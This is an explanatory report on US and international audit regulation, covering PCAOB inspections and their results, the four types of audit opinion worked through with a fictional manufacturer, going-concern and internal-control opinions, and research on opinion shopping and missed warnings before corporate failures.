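In the United States, companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the PCAOB checks some of the auditors' work afterwards. Unlike Gujarat's auditors in the second year of the experiment, US auditors are not paid for accuracy.

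### How the PCAOB checks audit firms

A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a US-listed company. To register, it has to agree to hand over documents and testimony on request, which gives the PCAOB much of its power. The PCAOB inspects every year the firms with more than 100 listed clients, including the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC), which audit companies worth about 80% of the US stock market. It inspects other firms that audit listed companies at least once every three years.

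Inspectors review part of an audit after the firm has issued its opinion. In 2025 they reviewed 64 Deloitte audits. They picked 48 because of their risks and 12 at random, and a team that studies new risks picked the other four. In each audit, the inspectors concentrated on difficult areas, most often revenue.

The inspectors work from the auditor's records and the company's public disclosures. They can tell whether the auditor did enough work to support the opinion, but they often cannot tell whether the accounts are wrong because they have no direct access to the company's managers or books.

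The most serious findings appear in Part I.A of an inspection report, which lists audits where the firm issued its opinion without enough appropriate evidence. At one maker of everyday consumer goods, for instance, Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices used to record some of the revenue. Its sample of sales was also too small because it had relied on controls that it had not properly tested. The prices may all have been right, but Deloitte did not have enough evidence to conclude that they were. Inspectors did not classify the opinion in any of the three deficient Deloitte audits as incorrect.

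The published reports leave out a good deal:

- **The client's name.** The report identifies each client only by a letter and an industry, such as "Issuer A – Consumer Staples", so shareholders cannot find out that their own company's audit was deficient.
- **Criticism of the firm's quality control.** The law keeps criticism of the firm's own systems for ensuring good audits secret for 12 months, and permanently if the firm fixes the problem to the board's satisfaction.
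- **Findings dropped before publication.** A firm receives a draft and has 30 days to challenge it. The public does not learn what the board removed.

The board publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality control when the firm fails to fix the problem. In September 2026 it released further parts of two older reports for that reason (*PCAOB Posts One New Inspection Report and Two Expanded Reports*, 2026).

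The PCAOB can fine firms and individuals, bar people from auditing listed companies, or cancel a firm's registration. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million for widespread cheating on training exams, the largest penalty it had imposed until then. Its disciplinary hearings are normally private, and an appeal to the SEC suspends the penalty, so an accused auditor may keep working for years without clients knowing about the case.

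Inspectors also need to be independent of the firms they inspect. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges that included using stolen information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. The information came from PCAOB staff, two of whom left to join KPMG, and KPMG staff used it to review the audit files again before the inspectors arrived.

### What the inspections find

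*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the share of inspected audits with Part I.A deficiencies at the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
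| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, so these rates do not describe all of a firm's audits. The PCAOB also warns that its choice of audits changes, so results are not necessarily comparable between years or firms. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, makes a similar point in its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), while welcoming the lower rates as progress.

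Results elsewhere are worse. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the US brokerage audits they examined in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports on a worldwide survey of the six largest audit networks, to which regulators in 52 jurisdictions contributed. The three-year average rate of inspection problems rose from 30% to 33%.

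George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved as much as the 2025 figures suggest. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the combined rate would have been 14% to 17% if the earlier trend had continued. He puts the odds that Ernst & Young's fall was due to chance at 1 in 6,000.

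Kramer suspects that the PCAOB's board, or possibly the SEC, removed findings that staff had proposed. He points out that the four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, while the previous year's all had the same date, and that the PCAOB published no study to explain the improvement. The PCAOB's chairman and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at Ernst & Young, and Kramer asks whether they stayed out of decisions about the firm. He admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

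There is some evidence against his theory. In September 2025, before the present chairman took office, Botic announced that preliminary results showed lower deficiency rates at all six firms, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The firm benefits from that explanation, but rates had been falling for two years, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

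Given the odds Kramer calculated, the result is unlikely to be chance, but either better audits or easier inspections could explain it. Comparing the draft and final reports would help distinguish the two. Kramer notes that clients' audit committees can ask their auditors for the drafts, and he thinks Congress could obtain them too.

### The PCAOB in late 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have closed the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, which it can do at will because of a 2010 Supreme Court ruling. In January 2026 it named Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, as chairman (SEC, 2026).

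The SEC also controls the PCAOB's budget, which is funded mainly by a levy on listed companies and brokers. It approved $362.1 million for 2026, a cut of 9.4%. The PCAOB planned to reduce its staff from 864 to 817 over the year, according to its *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. In November the board approved a further cut, to $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The SEC has yet to approve it.

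Critics of the old PCAOB thought it cost too much and asked too much of firms. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in a budget announcement (SEC, 2026) that the levy "functions as a tax" on companies and that the SEC had to guard against excessive burdens. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, one board member asked why the regulator had hired more inspectors when deficiency rates rose but did not plan to cut their number when rates fell.

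Defenders reply that the pressure of inspections is one reason the rates fell. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) gives them some support. It compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections and others in countries that did not, such as China at the time. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with inspections making auditors more careful.

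Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on each firm's quality control system. The argument is that one weakness in a firm's training or supervision can spoil hundreds of audits, while inspectors can read only a few dozen files. Logothetis also said that using firms' internal assessments to find risky audits might let the PCAOB inspect more of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026).

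The board amended its quality-control standard, QC 1000, in September 2026. The SEC approved the changes on 2 November, as Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. In June the board had proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

Critics of the new direction think the PCAOB is growing closer to the firms it inspects. Enforcement actions fell in 2025. Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that in August 2026 the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. Its new five-year plan focuses enforcement on misconduct that has caused demonstrable financial damage, so it may pay less attention to an auditor who breaks the independence rules if no investor has yet lost money.

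The move towards quality control could also leave the public with less information. Findings about individual audits appear in the published report, but the law keeps quality-control criticisms secret for at least a year. The board has asked for ideas on how to report the results of the new inspections and has promised in its plan to be more open about findings. But it cannot publish quality-control criticisms sooner unless Congress changes the law.

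## What do the four audit opinions mean, and how does an auditor choose?

At the end of an audit, the auditor must either give an opinion on the accounts or state that it cannot give one. For US-listed companies, the rules for a clean opinion are in the PCAOB's AS 3101, and the rules for the alternatives are in the PCAOB's *AS 3105*. Many other countries use the international standard in IRBA's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, a copy from South Africa's audit regulator. Under both sets of rules, there are four possible results:

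- an unqualified or clean opinion, that the accounts are fair in all material respects;
- a qualified opinion, that the accounts are fair except for a named matter;
- an adverse opinion, that the accounts are not fair;
- a disclaimer of opinion, in which the auditor gives no opinion, usually because it could not get enough evidence.

An auditor can give a clean opinion only if it has carried out every procedure it considered necessary and found nothing wrong. A gap in the evidence can therefore rule out a clean opinion even if the accounts are correct.

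### The decision grid

The auditor's choice depends on the kind of problem and on how much of the accounts it affects. ISA 705 includes a grid much like this one:

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor lacks enough evidence to tell | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

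An auditor who finds no material problem of either kind gives a clean opinion.

The columns are harder to apply than the rows, because there is no fixed percentage at which a problem becomes pervasive. Under ISA 705, the auditor treats a problem as pervasive if any one of these is true:

- it affects the accounts generally, and not just particular items;
- it affects only particular items, but they make up a substantial proportion of the accounts, or could do so;
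- it concerns a disclosure that is fundamental to readers' understanding of the accounts.

When evidence is missing, the auditor has to apply these tests to possible errors, judging how wrong the accounts could be and how many figures an undetected error would change.

The PCAOB lists factors for auditors to weigh, including pervasiveness, the amount of money, the item's importance to the company, and the effect on the accounts as a whole.

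### One company, five sets of facts

Norbridge Tools, a fictional manufacturer, reports a profit of $100 million and net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) of $600 million. Its auditor has set materiality at $5 million. Each case below changes one fact about accounts that are otherwise correct, and ignores tax.

**Clean opinion.** Norbridge recorded some sales a week too early, which overstated its profit by $2 million, and its managers decline to correct the error. The opinion is clean because the error is well below $5 million and the auditor has found no others. It would also be clean if the error were $12 million and the managers corrected it, because the opinion covers the final published accounts.

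**Qualified opinion for a misstatement.** Norbridge holds $150 million of inventory, including old drills that cost $20 million to make and will sell for $8 million. Accounting standards require the lower figure, but the managers insist on using the cost. Inventory and profit are both $12 million too high as a result, and the true profit is $88 million. The error is material but affects only a few figures, which readers can correct if the auditor tells them the amount.

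If the drills were overvalued by $60 million, two competent auditors might disagree. One might qualify the opinion because the error still comes from a single item. The other might give an adverse opinion because the error makes up 60% of the reported profit.

**Adverse opinion.** Norbridge has left a subsidiary out of its accounts. The subsidiary lost $90 million during the year and owes its banks $400 million. Including it would cut the group's profit to $10 million and change the figures for sales, costs, assets, debts and cash. Readers could not correct these accounts by adjusting one or two lines.

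**Qualified opinion for missing evidence.** Norbridge owns 30% of a foreign parts maker and records the stake at $20 million. The parts maker will not let the auditor see its books or speak to its managers, and the auditor has no other way to check the figure. The stake may be worth $20 million or nothing. The possible error is well above $5 million, but it is limited to the stake and the income from it, so the auditor gives a qualified opinion.

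**Disclaimer of opinion.** The parts maker refuses the same access, but this time Norbridge records its stake at $550 million. The missing evidence still concerns only one item, but that item makes up more than 90% of Norbridge's net assets, so the auditor cannot give an opinion on the accounts as a whole. IRBA's text has a similar example involving a joint venture.

The PCAOB does not allow an auditor to use a disclaimer to avoid telling a client that its accounts are wrong. An auditor who has enough evidence of a material misstatement must give a qualified or adverse opinion. An auditor who disclaims for lack of evidence must still report any other problems it knows about, so Norbridge's auditor would have to report the problem with the drills even if it disclaimed because evidence about the parts maker was missing.

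Under ISA 705, an auditor who expects to give anything other than a clean opinion must tell the board the reason and the planned wording. The company can then supply more evidence or correct the accounts, which helps explain why adverse opinions on listed companies' accounts are rare.

### Why the rules control the wording

Companies usually want a qualification to sound as mild as possible, but auditors have little freedom over the wording. The PCAOB requires a qualified opinion to include the word "except" or "exception" in a phrase such as "except for". It bans "subject to" and "with the foregoing explanation" because they are not clear or forceful enough. ISA 705 bans the same phrases.

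If an auditor wrote that Norbridge's accounts were fair "subject to the valuation of inventory", a reader might think the valuation was just awaiting a final check. "Except for" makes clear that the auditor gives no assurance on the inventory figure. The PCAOB also bans auditors from writing that accounts are fair "when read in conjunction with Note 1". Readers could easily misunderstand this phrase, because the notes are already part of the accounts.

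The exception must concern the accounts, not the auditor's difficulties. For the $20 million stake, the auditor has to make the exception for any adjustments it might have found necessary had it been able to examine the evidence. Readers then know that they should not rely on the $20 million or on the income from the stake. The auditor may not write that the accounts are fair except for a limitation on the scope of the audit, since that wouldn't tell readers which figures might be wrong.

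Auditors following international standards write "except for the effects" when they have found a misstatement and "except for the possible effects" when they lack evidence. Readers who know this convention can tell the two situations apart by the word "possible".

The auditor must also give its reasons and, where practicable, the amounts. For the old drills, it would state that inventory and profit are $12 million too high. If the company has left out information that accounting standards require, the auditor should normally publish it in the audit report, provided it is easy to get from the company's records. But the auditor does not have to prepare the company's accounts. If Norbridge refused to publish a cash flow statement, for example, the auditor would qualify its opinion and report the omission.

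An auditor that gives an adverse opinion or a disclaimer may not soften it by vouching for individual items, such as the cash balance. The PCAOB is concerned that such reassurance would overshadow or contradict the main message. For the same reason, an auditor that disclaims an opinion may not list the procedures it did perform. It also writes that "we were engaged to audit" the accounts, because it would be untrue to write "we have audited" them.

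### When the client restricts the audit

In the foreign parts maker example, another company refused access, and Norbridge may have been unable to do anything about it. The rules are stricter when the client itself is responsible. Under paragraph .07 of AS 3105, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion if the client's restrictions significantly limit the scope of the audit.

Suppose customers owe Norbridge $80 million, and the managers forbid the auditor to write to the customers to confirm the debts. If the auditor had instead started work too late to send the letters, it could check whether the customers had since paid, and if that evidence was good enough, it would not need to mention the missing letters in its report. A ban by the managers is more worrying because they may know what the customers would say. The auditor therefore has less reason to assume that any error is small,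 which probably explains the stricter rule.

ISA 705 sets out the steps for an auditor in this position:

1. Ask the managers to lift the restriction.
2. If they refuse, tell the board and look for other evidence.
3. If the other evidence is not enough, and the possible errors are material but not pervasive, give a qualified opinion.
4. If the possible errors could be pervasive, withdraw from the audit where this is practicable and lawful, and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

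The international rule is more lenient than the American one when a restriction affects only part of the accounts. An auditor following ISA 705 might give Norbridge a qualified opinion over the $80 million. Under PCAOB rules, the auditor would ordinarily disclaim an opinion if the restriction significantly limited the audit.

The American approach gives managers a stronger reason to cooperate, because they cannot count on getting only a qualified ("except for") opinion if they withhold an awkward piece of evidence. But it still relies on the auditor to decide that a restriction is significant, against the client's wishes.

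A client cannot get around the rule by hiring someone else to do the test. The PCAOB's *AI 23* ("AI" here means "auditing interpretation") covers companies that pay an outside firm to count their inventory. The auditor may then be able to do less work, but must still study the firm's methods, watch it at work, and make or observe some of the counts. If the client tries to limit this work, that is also a restriction on the audit.

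### When nobody knows what will happen

Paragraphs .12 to .15 of AS 3105 deal with events that have not happened yet, such as the result of a lawsuit. Managers must estimate the effect on the accounts or, if they cannot make a reasonable estimate, disclose the required information. The auditor then judges whether there is enough evidence to support the managers' analysis, but cannot expect proof of an outcome that is not yet known. If the evidence is sufficient and the company has disclosed the matter properly, a clean opinion is ordinarily appropriate.

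Suppose Norbridge has sold a million drills with batteries that may overheat. It expects to replace some of them over the next three years and has set aside $30 million to do so. Nobody knows the final cost, but the auditor could still give any of the four opinions.

| What the auditor finds | Opinion |
|---|---|
| Test results and past recalls support an estimate of about $30 million, and the notes explain the uncertainty | Clean |
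| Norbridge's engineers tested 2,000 batteries, but the managers have deleted the results or will not release them | Qualified or disclaimer, because evidence exists or did exist and the auditor cannot get it |
| The test results point to a cost of about $55 million | Qualified or adverse, because the estimate is unreasonable and profit is $25 million too high |
| The estimate is reasonable, but the notes leave out required information about the recall | Qualified or adverse, because the disclosure is inadequate |

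The auditor has to consider the evidence that "is, or should be, available", so a company cannot protect a doubtful estimate by throwing away the records needed to check it. The case is harder if the company never tested the batteries, because it has not withheld anything. The auditor may still conclude that the remaining evidence does not support the $30 million. Reviewers of AI risk assessments would face similar questions about tests that a developer never ran or will not share.

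Possible losses, like errors, can be material in total even if each is small, so the PCAOB tells auditors to consider them both individually and together.

ISA 705 also requires auditors to disclaim an opinion in extremely rare cases where several uncertainties might affect one another and the auditor can't judge their combined effect, despite having enough evidence about each.

### Critical audit matters

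A clean opinion on its own doesn't show which parts of the audit were difficult, so auditors of most US-listed companies must also describe any critical audit matters in the same report. These are matters that the auditor discussed, or was required to discuss, with the board's audit committee. They must also relate to a material part of the accounts and have required especially challenging, subjective or complex judgment. The PCAOB expects most audits to have at least one.

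The auditor has to explain why the matter was difficult and how the audit addressed it, and point readers to the relevant part of the accounts. Norbridge's battery recall would probably qualify. The auditor might write that the cost depends heavily on how many batteries fail, and that it compared the estimate with test results and earlier recalls.

The auditor could not use this passage to hint that it was unsure about the $30 million. The PCAOB forbids language that weakens the opinion or implies a separate opinion on one item, and a critical audit matter cannot replace a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion or a disclaimer. Readers therefore learn which judgments were hardest for the auditor, but not how close the company came to getting a worse opinion.

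The PCAOB adopted this requirement after more than six years of consultation (SEC, *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules*, 2017). The audit report had changed little since the 1940s, even though accounts relied increasingly on estimates and investors wanted more information from the auditor. The PCAOB kept what it called the "pass/fail" opinion and added the new descriptions alongside it. The requirement took effect for the largest companies in 2019 and for most others at the end of 2020.

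Investors and the larger audit firms generally supported the change, though the firms wanted modifications. Some smaller firms, companies and audit committee members objected that the descriptions would raise costs, repeat what companies already disclosed, or reveal information that companies did not have to publish. The final rule does not normally require the auditor to reveal non-public information about the company unless readers need it to understand the matter.

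### Going-concern warnings

An auditor may also have to warn that the company could fail. The PCAOB's *AS 2415* requires the auditor to consider whether there is substantial doubt that the company can continue as a going concern, which broadly means staying in business and paying its debts on time. The evaluation covers no more than one year beyond the date of the accounts.

Suppose Norbridge must repay a $200 million bank loan in eight months and has not found a new lender. The managers plan to sell a factory. The auditor has to judge whether the sale is likely to go through and raise enough money. If substantial doubt remains, the auditor says so in a paragraph immediately after the opinion.

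The warning does not change the opinion. Norbridge can still receive a clean opinion if its accounts properly disclose the danger, but inadequate disclosure may lead to a qualified or adverse one. According to the PCAOB's interpretation, even a company that is closing down can receive a clean opinion if it uses the correct accounting method for a liquidation and makes adequate disclosures.

The PCAOB also requires this paragraph to include the terms "substantial doubt" and "going concern", and bars the auditor from making its conclusion conditional. The auditor could not write, for example, that there is substantial doubt "unless Norbridge finds a new lender", because it has to decide whether the doubt exists now.

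The absence of a warning does not guarantee that the company will survive, because the auditor is not responsible for predicting the future. The PCAOB has considered revising the standard, partly because accounting rules now require managers to assess and disclose the company's prospects of survival themselves.

### The opinion on internal controls

Auditors of larger US-listed companies also give a separate opinion on the company's internal controls over financial reporting, under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*. The auditor must give an adverse opinion if it finds even one material weakness. A material weakness is a flaw, or a combination of flaws, in these controls that creates a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or catch a material misstatement in time.

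An auditor can give an adverse opinion on controls even if no error has happened. Suppose one clerk at Norbridge can add a new supplier to the payment system and approve payments to it, and nobody reviews either step. The auditor checks the year's payments and finds them all genuine. The accounts are correct, so the auditor gives them a clean opinion. But the clerk could have paid more than $5 million to a false supplier without anyone noticing, so the opinion on controls is adverse.

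The auditor cannot conclude that a control works just because the payments were genuine. The PCAOB requires the auditor to test the control directly. The auditor must also consider whether another procedure makes up for the flaw. If the finance director reviewed all new suppliers each month, closely enough to catch a material fraud, the clerk's powers might not be a material weakness.

The PCAOB also lists events that may indicate a material weakness. These include fraud by senior managers, however small the amount, and a material error that the auditor found and the company's own controls would have missed. If Norbridge's managers corrected such an error, the company could receive a clean opinion on its accounts but an adverse one on its controls.

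An auditor cannot give a qualified opinion for a material weakness. Guidance on PwC's website rules out saying that controls were effective "except for" a particular weakness. An older standard had allowed this, and some people wanted to keep the option when the PCAOB wrote its first rules for opinions on controls in 2004. Others replied that this would create two classes of material weakness, one of which was not so material. The PCAOB agreed, mainly because managers could not call their own controls effective if there was a material weakness.

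If anything restricts the scope of an audit of controls, the PCAOB requires the auditor to disclaim an opinion or withdraw, so missing evidence does not lead to a qualified opinion on controls either.

The opinion covers the company's controls on a single date, the end of its financial year. If that date is 31 December, Norbridge could start in September to require a second person to approve payments, give the auditor enough time to test the change, and receive a clean opinion for the year. The auditor must also warn readers that controls may become inadequate if conditions change or staff stop following them.

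## How much do audit opinions tell the public?

Auditors can issue four types of opinion, but investors in US-listed companies almost always see a clean (unqualified) one. The SEC does not normally accept accounts with any of the other three, so companies have to settle most disputes with their auditors before they publish.

### Why almost every published opinion is clean

In practice, SEC staff reject accounts if the auditor has qualified the opinion because of the scope of the audit, the accounting principles or incomplete disclosures, under Topic 1.E of the SEC's *Codification of Staff Accounting Bulletins*. The SEC's rule on audit reports, Rule 2-02 of Regulation S-X, appears to allow auditors to criticise accounts, though. According to the text on FindLaw, an auditor who takes exception to something must identify it clearly and, where practicable, give its effect on the accounts.

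The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017) rules out adverse opinions and disclaimers. The SEC staff also conclude that a company has not had the required audit if the auditor could not carry out every procedure that professional standards require. If the accounts depart from accounting standards, the staff presume that they are misleading, even if the company explains the departure in the notes.

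A company that files such accounts anyway counts as late. It can then lose the use of Form S-3, a short form that lets established companies sell new shares quickly. The staff occasionally accept a qualified opinion, but the company must get a waiver before filing.

Suppose Norbridge Tools, the fictional manufacturer whose old drills are overvalued by $12 million, is listed in New York. Its managers can't accept a qualified opinion and leave investors to adjust the figures. They have to correct the inventory's value, convince the auditor that their figure is right, or find a more agreeable auditor. Most would presumably correct the value, because a $12 million cut in profit does less damage than missing the filing deadline.

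A high share of clean opinions therefore does not show that auditors are lenient. When an auditor finds an error and the managers correct it, shareholders get accurate accounts, which is the purpose of the audit. This defence is reasonable, but counting published opinions cannot test it, because a clean opinion looks the same whether the managers corrected an error, the auditor missed one, or there was none. Auditors' working papers record the errors they find. PCAOB inspectors can read these papers, but shareholders cannot.

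### The bad news that does appear

The SEC accepts accounts with a going-concern warning if the company prominently explains its difficulties and its plan to survive. According to Ideagen's *Going concern opinions*, auditors gave such warnings in 19.6% of more than 6,700 annual reports for the 2025 financial year. The rate was 36% among smaller companies and 0.3% among "large accelerated filers", broadly those with at least $700 million of publicly held shares.

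The number of going concern opinions issued each year peaked at 2,853 in 2008. It had fallen to 1,515 by 2023, according to The Trusted Professional's *Number of Going Concern Opinions Decreased by 31% Since 2004*. A fall may mean only that weak companies have disappeared. When the number dropped in 2014, Donald Whalen of the data firm Audit Analytics found that most of the decrease came from companies that had received a going concern opinion the year before and then left the market.

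SEC staff do not list an adverse opinion on internal controls as a reason to reject a filing. In fiscal 2025, 3.8% of large accelerated filers reported ineffective controls, compared with 37.3% of the smallest class of companies, according to Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*. These rates appear to come from managers' own assessments, but auditors of the large companies probably reach similar results because they apply the same material-weakness test.

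The SEC does not require auditors to give an opinion on controls at the smallest class of companies, or at many recently listed ones. Investors therefore have no independent opinion on controls at the companies where managers report problems almost ten times as often.

Many companies also get bad results year after year. In fiscal 2025, 76% of adverse reports by managers followed one from the year before, and 83.6% cited a shortage of accounting staff or training. A small company may well decide that avoiding the embarrassment of an adverse report isn't worth the cost of another accountant.

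### Warnings before companies fail

Outsiders cannot see the corrections made before a clean opinion, but they can compare going-concern warnings with what later happened to the companies. *Reward for failure* (Brackley, Jabbour and Ji, 2024) examined the audit reports of the 250 largest listed UK companies that collapsed between 2010 and 2022. In three-quarters of cases, the auditor gave no going-concern warning in the year before the collapse.

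Among the Big Four, the share of failed clients that received a warning ranged from 20% at Ernst & Young to 38% at KPMG, compared with 17% at other firms. Thirty-eight of the companies had declared dividends in their last accounts, including ten that had made a loss.

Of the failed companies, 39 had reported both a loss and debts greater than their assets, but only 20 of those received a warning, according to *Audit quality*, published by the accounting firm Kreston Reeves. Some companies fail because of a shock that no auditor could have foreseen, and a few of the 19 that received no warning may have been promised support by a parent company or bank, but auditors still seem to have missed or discounted some fairly obvious signs.

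ICAEW, which represents the profession, replied that the researchers had given too little weight to the role of company directors and to the government's decision to drop reforms. It also said that the Financial Reporting Council had rated a growing proportion of audits as good since 2018. That may be true, but it does not explain why so many of the earlier failures came without a warning.

American auditors appear to have done better. According to the literature review in *There's No Place Like Home*, studies published between 1989 and 2005 repeatedly found that auditors had issued warnings before about half of bankruptcies. The British and American figures come from different periods and define failure differently, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

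Auditors may also have become more careful when the economy worsened. *The Global Financial Crisis* examines financially stressed US companies that went bankrupt between 2004 and 2010. It finds that, after controlling for other factors, auditors were more likely to have warned about these companies once the crisis had begun, although regulators and the press were complaining at the time about a lack of warnings.

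All these studies start from companies that failed, so they provide little evidence about false alarms. An auditor could catch every failure by issuing a warning to every weak company, but investors would soon ignore the warnings. In the United States, more than 70% of the going-concern warnings for fiscal 2025 repeated one from the previous year, so those companies had survived for at least a year after an auditor first doubted that they would.

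### Carillion and Wirecard

Carillion was a British construction company that also ran services for hospitals, schools and prisons. In March 2017 KPMG gave its 2016 accounts a clean opinion with no going-concern warning. Four months later Carillion cut the value of its contracts by £845 million, and in January 2018 it collapsed.

The Financial Reporting Council fined KPMG £21 million in 2023 over its work on Carillion. The Council found that the auditors had failed to respond to signs that Carillion's core operations were losing money and that the company was relying on unsustainable short-term measures to obtain cash.

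Much of Carillion's reported profit depended on forecasts of what its contracts would earn, and an honest auditor can misjudge a forecast. The regulator penalised KPMG for poor audit work, not for failing to foresee the collapse.

Clean audit opinions can be badly wrong even on facts that an auditor should be able to verify. Ernst & Young's German firm gave clean opinions on the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, up to 2018. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of the cash in its books, about a quarter of its total assets, probably did not exist. Accountants have standard ways to check a bank balance, such as asking the bank directly.

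### Shopping for a better opinion

A bad opinion can lower a company's share price and make it harder to raise money, so managers have good reason to avoid one. They can do this by switching to a more lenient auditor, a practice known as opinion shopping.

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, used UK data to show that comparing the last opinion from a company's old auditor with the first from its new one is a misleading test of opinion shopping. Earlier researchers had made this comparison and concluded that opinion shopping did not work, because the new opinions were generally no better.

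Suppose a company received a clean opinion last year, but its business has since got worse. Its current auditor has an 80% chance of giving it an unfavourable opinion this year, and a rival firm has a 50% chance. The company switches and gets an unfavourable opinion anyway. Comparing its opinions before and after the switch would make switching look harmful, even though it cut the risk of an unfavourable opinion by 30 percentage points.

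The right comparison is between the opinions that the two auditors would give in the same year, but only one of them gives an opinion. Lennox therefore estimated the missing one, in three steps:

1. He collected data on companies that changed auditors and on companies that kept them.
2. He used a statistical model to predict each company's chance of an unfavourable opinion if it stayed with its auditor and if it switched.
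3. He tested whether companies with more to gain from switching were more likely to switch.

The predicted advantage was a highly significant predictor of which companies changed auditors. When Lennox followed earlier researchers in leaving out companies that had kept their auditors, the evidence of opinion shopping disappeared.

Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied the same method to US auditor dismissals between 1996 and 1998 and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of them. These dismissals came significantly later in the reporting period than others, perhaps because managers waited to see which opinion the auditor was likely to give, or wanted to leave the new firm less time to find problems.

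Audit committees were less likely to approve auditor dismissals that looked like opinion shopping. But independent directors were more likely to leave committees that had disapproved. Whether managers pushed them out or they resigned because they wanted no part in the decision, the company lost the directors most likely to object the next time.

At the time, US companies had to announce a change of auditor promptly, while UK companies did not have to notify the London Stock Exchange. Lennox found opinion shopping in both countries, so the US rules did not prevent it, although they may have reduced it.

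His results depend on how well the model predicts opinions that no auditor ever gave, and a company may have changed auditors for a reason the model leaves out. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, used his method on Spanish companies and found that opinion-shopping worked when a company switched to another audit firm, but not when it switched to a different partner within the same firm. Their study supports his finding but relies on the same kind of prediction.

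Companies may also shop for opinions on their internal controls. They do so more often when investors are optimistic, according to the American Accounting Association's *Investor Sentiment and Audit Opinion Shopping*.

Auditors also respond to the risk that investors will sue them. In 1995 Congress made such lawsuits harder to bring. A study in the Journal of Accountancy of 383 listed companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 1998 found that auditors became less likely to issue going-concern warnings after the change. An auditor may lose a client by issuing a warning, so auditors have less reason to issue one when they are less likely to be sued for staying silent.

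### What people expect of an audit

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit promises and what auditors undertake to do. A clean opinion means only that the auditor has reasonable assurance that the accounts are fair, but many people think it means that the company is healthy and free of fraud.

Going-concern warnings are a good example. Adam Leaver, who directs the research group behind the study of 250 UK failures, said auditors were failing in their "basic duty to warn" shareholders that companies could go bust (University of Sheffield, *New report from The Audit Reform Lab reveals scale of audit failure*). Read and Yezegel (2016), in *Auditor Tenure and Going Concern Opinions for Bankrupt Clients*, went further by defining every bankruptcy without a prior warning as an audit failure.

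The PCAOB's standard does not hold auditors responsible for predicting the future. An auditor might reasonably judge that a company has an 85% chance of surviving the year, give no warning, and then see it fail.

Read and Yezegel's definition is convenient for research because anyone can observe a bankruptcy, but it treats that auditor the same as one who ignored the evidence. The profession can be tempted to make the opposite mistake and blame public misunderstanding for cases such as Carillion, where the regulator found that the auditors had not done their job.

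The form of the report causes some of the confusion. The Center for Audit Quality's *Auditor Reporting* (2020) explains that a report can be "clean" even if it includes a going-concern warning.

The newer descriptions of critical audit matters help less than might be expected. In fiscal 2024, only 37% of audit reports with a going-concern warning included such a description, compared with 68% of all reports, according to Ideagen's *The mystery of the missing going concern critical audit matters*. This may be partly because smaller companies receive most of the warnings, and some smaller companies are exempt from the requirement to include these descriptions.

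The UK government planned to require companies themselves to publish an annual resilience statement on how they were managing risks over the short, medium and long term, but it withdrew the proposal. After ministers also dropped the wider audit reforms in January 2026, investor and business groups told the business secretary in a letter that more companies might collapse without adequate warning, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Groups Warn Axing Audit Reform Risks More Corporate Collapses* (2026).

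### Bad verdicts without a market penalty

Governments have no stock market listing to lose, so they can publish accounts on which the auditor has given no opinion. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, audits the federal government's combined accounts. In *Financial Audit* (2026), GAO disclaimed an opinion on the main accounts for fiscal 2025, as it had for every year since 1997, the first year for which the government prepared combined accounts.

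It gave three main reasons: serious problems at the Department of Defense, difficulty matching transactions between federal agencies, and weaknesses in how the government compiles the combined accounts.

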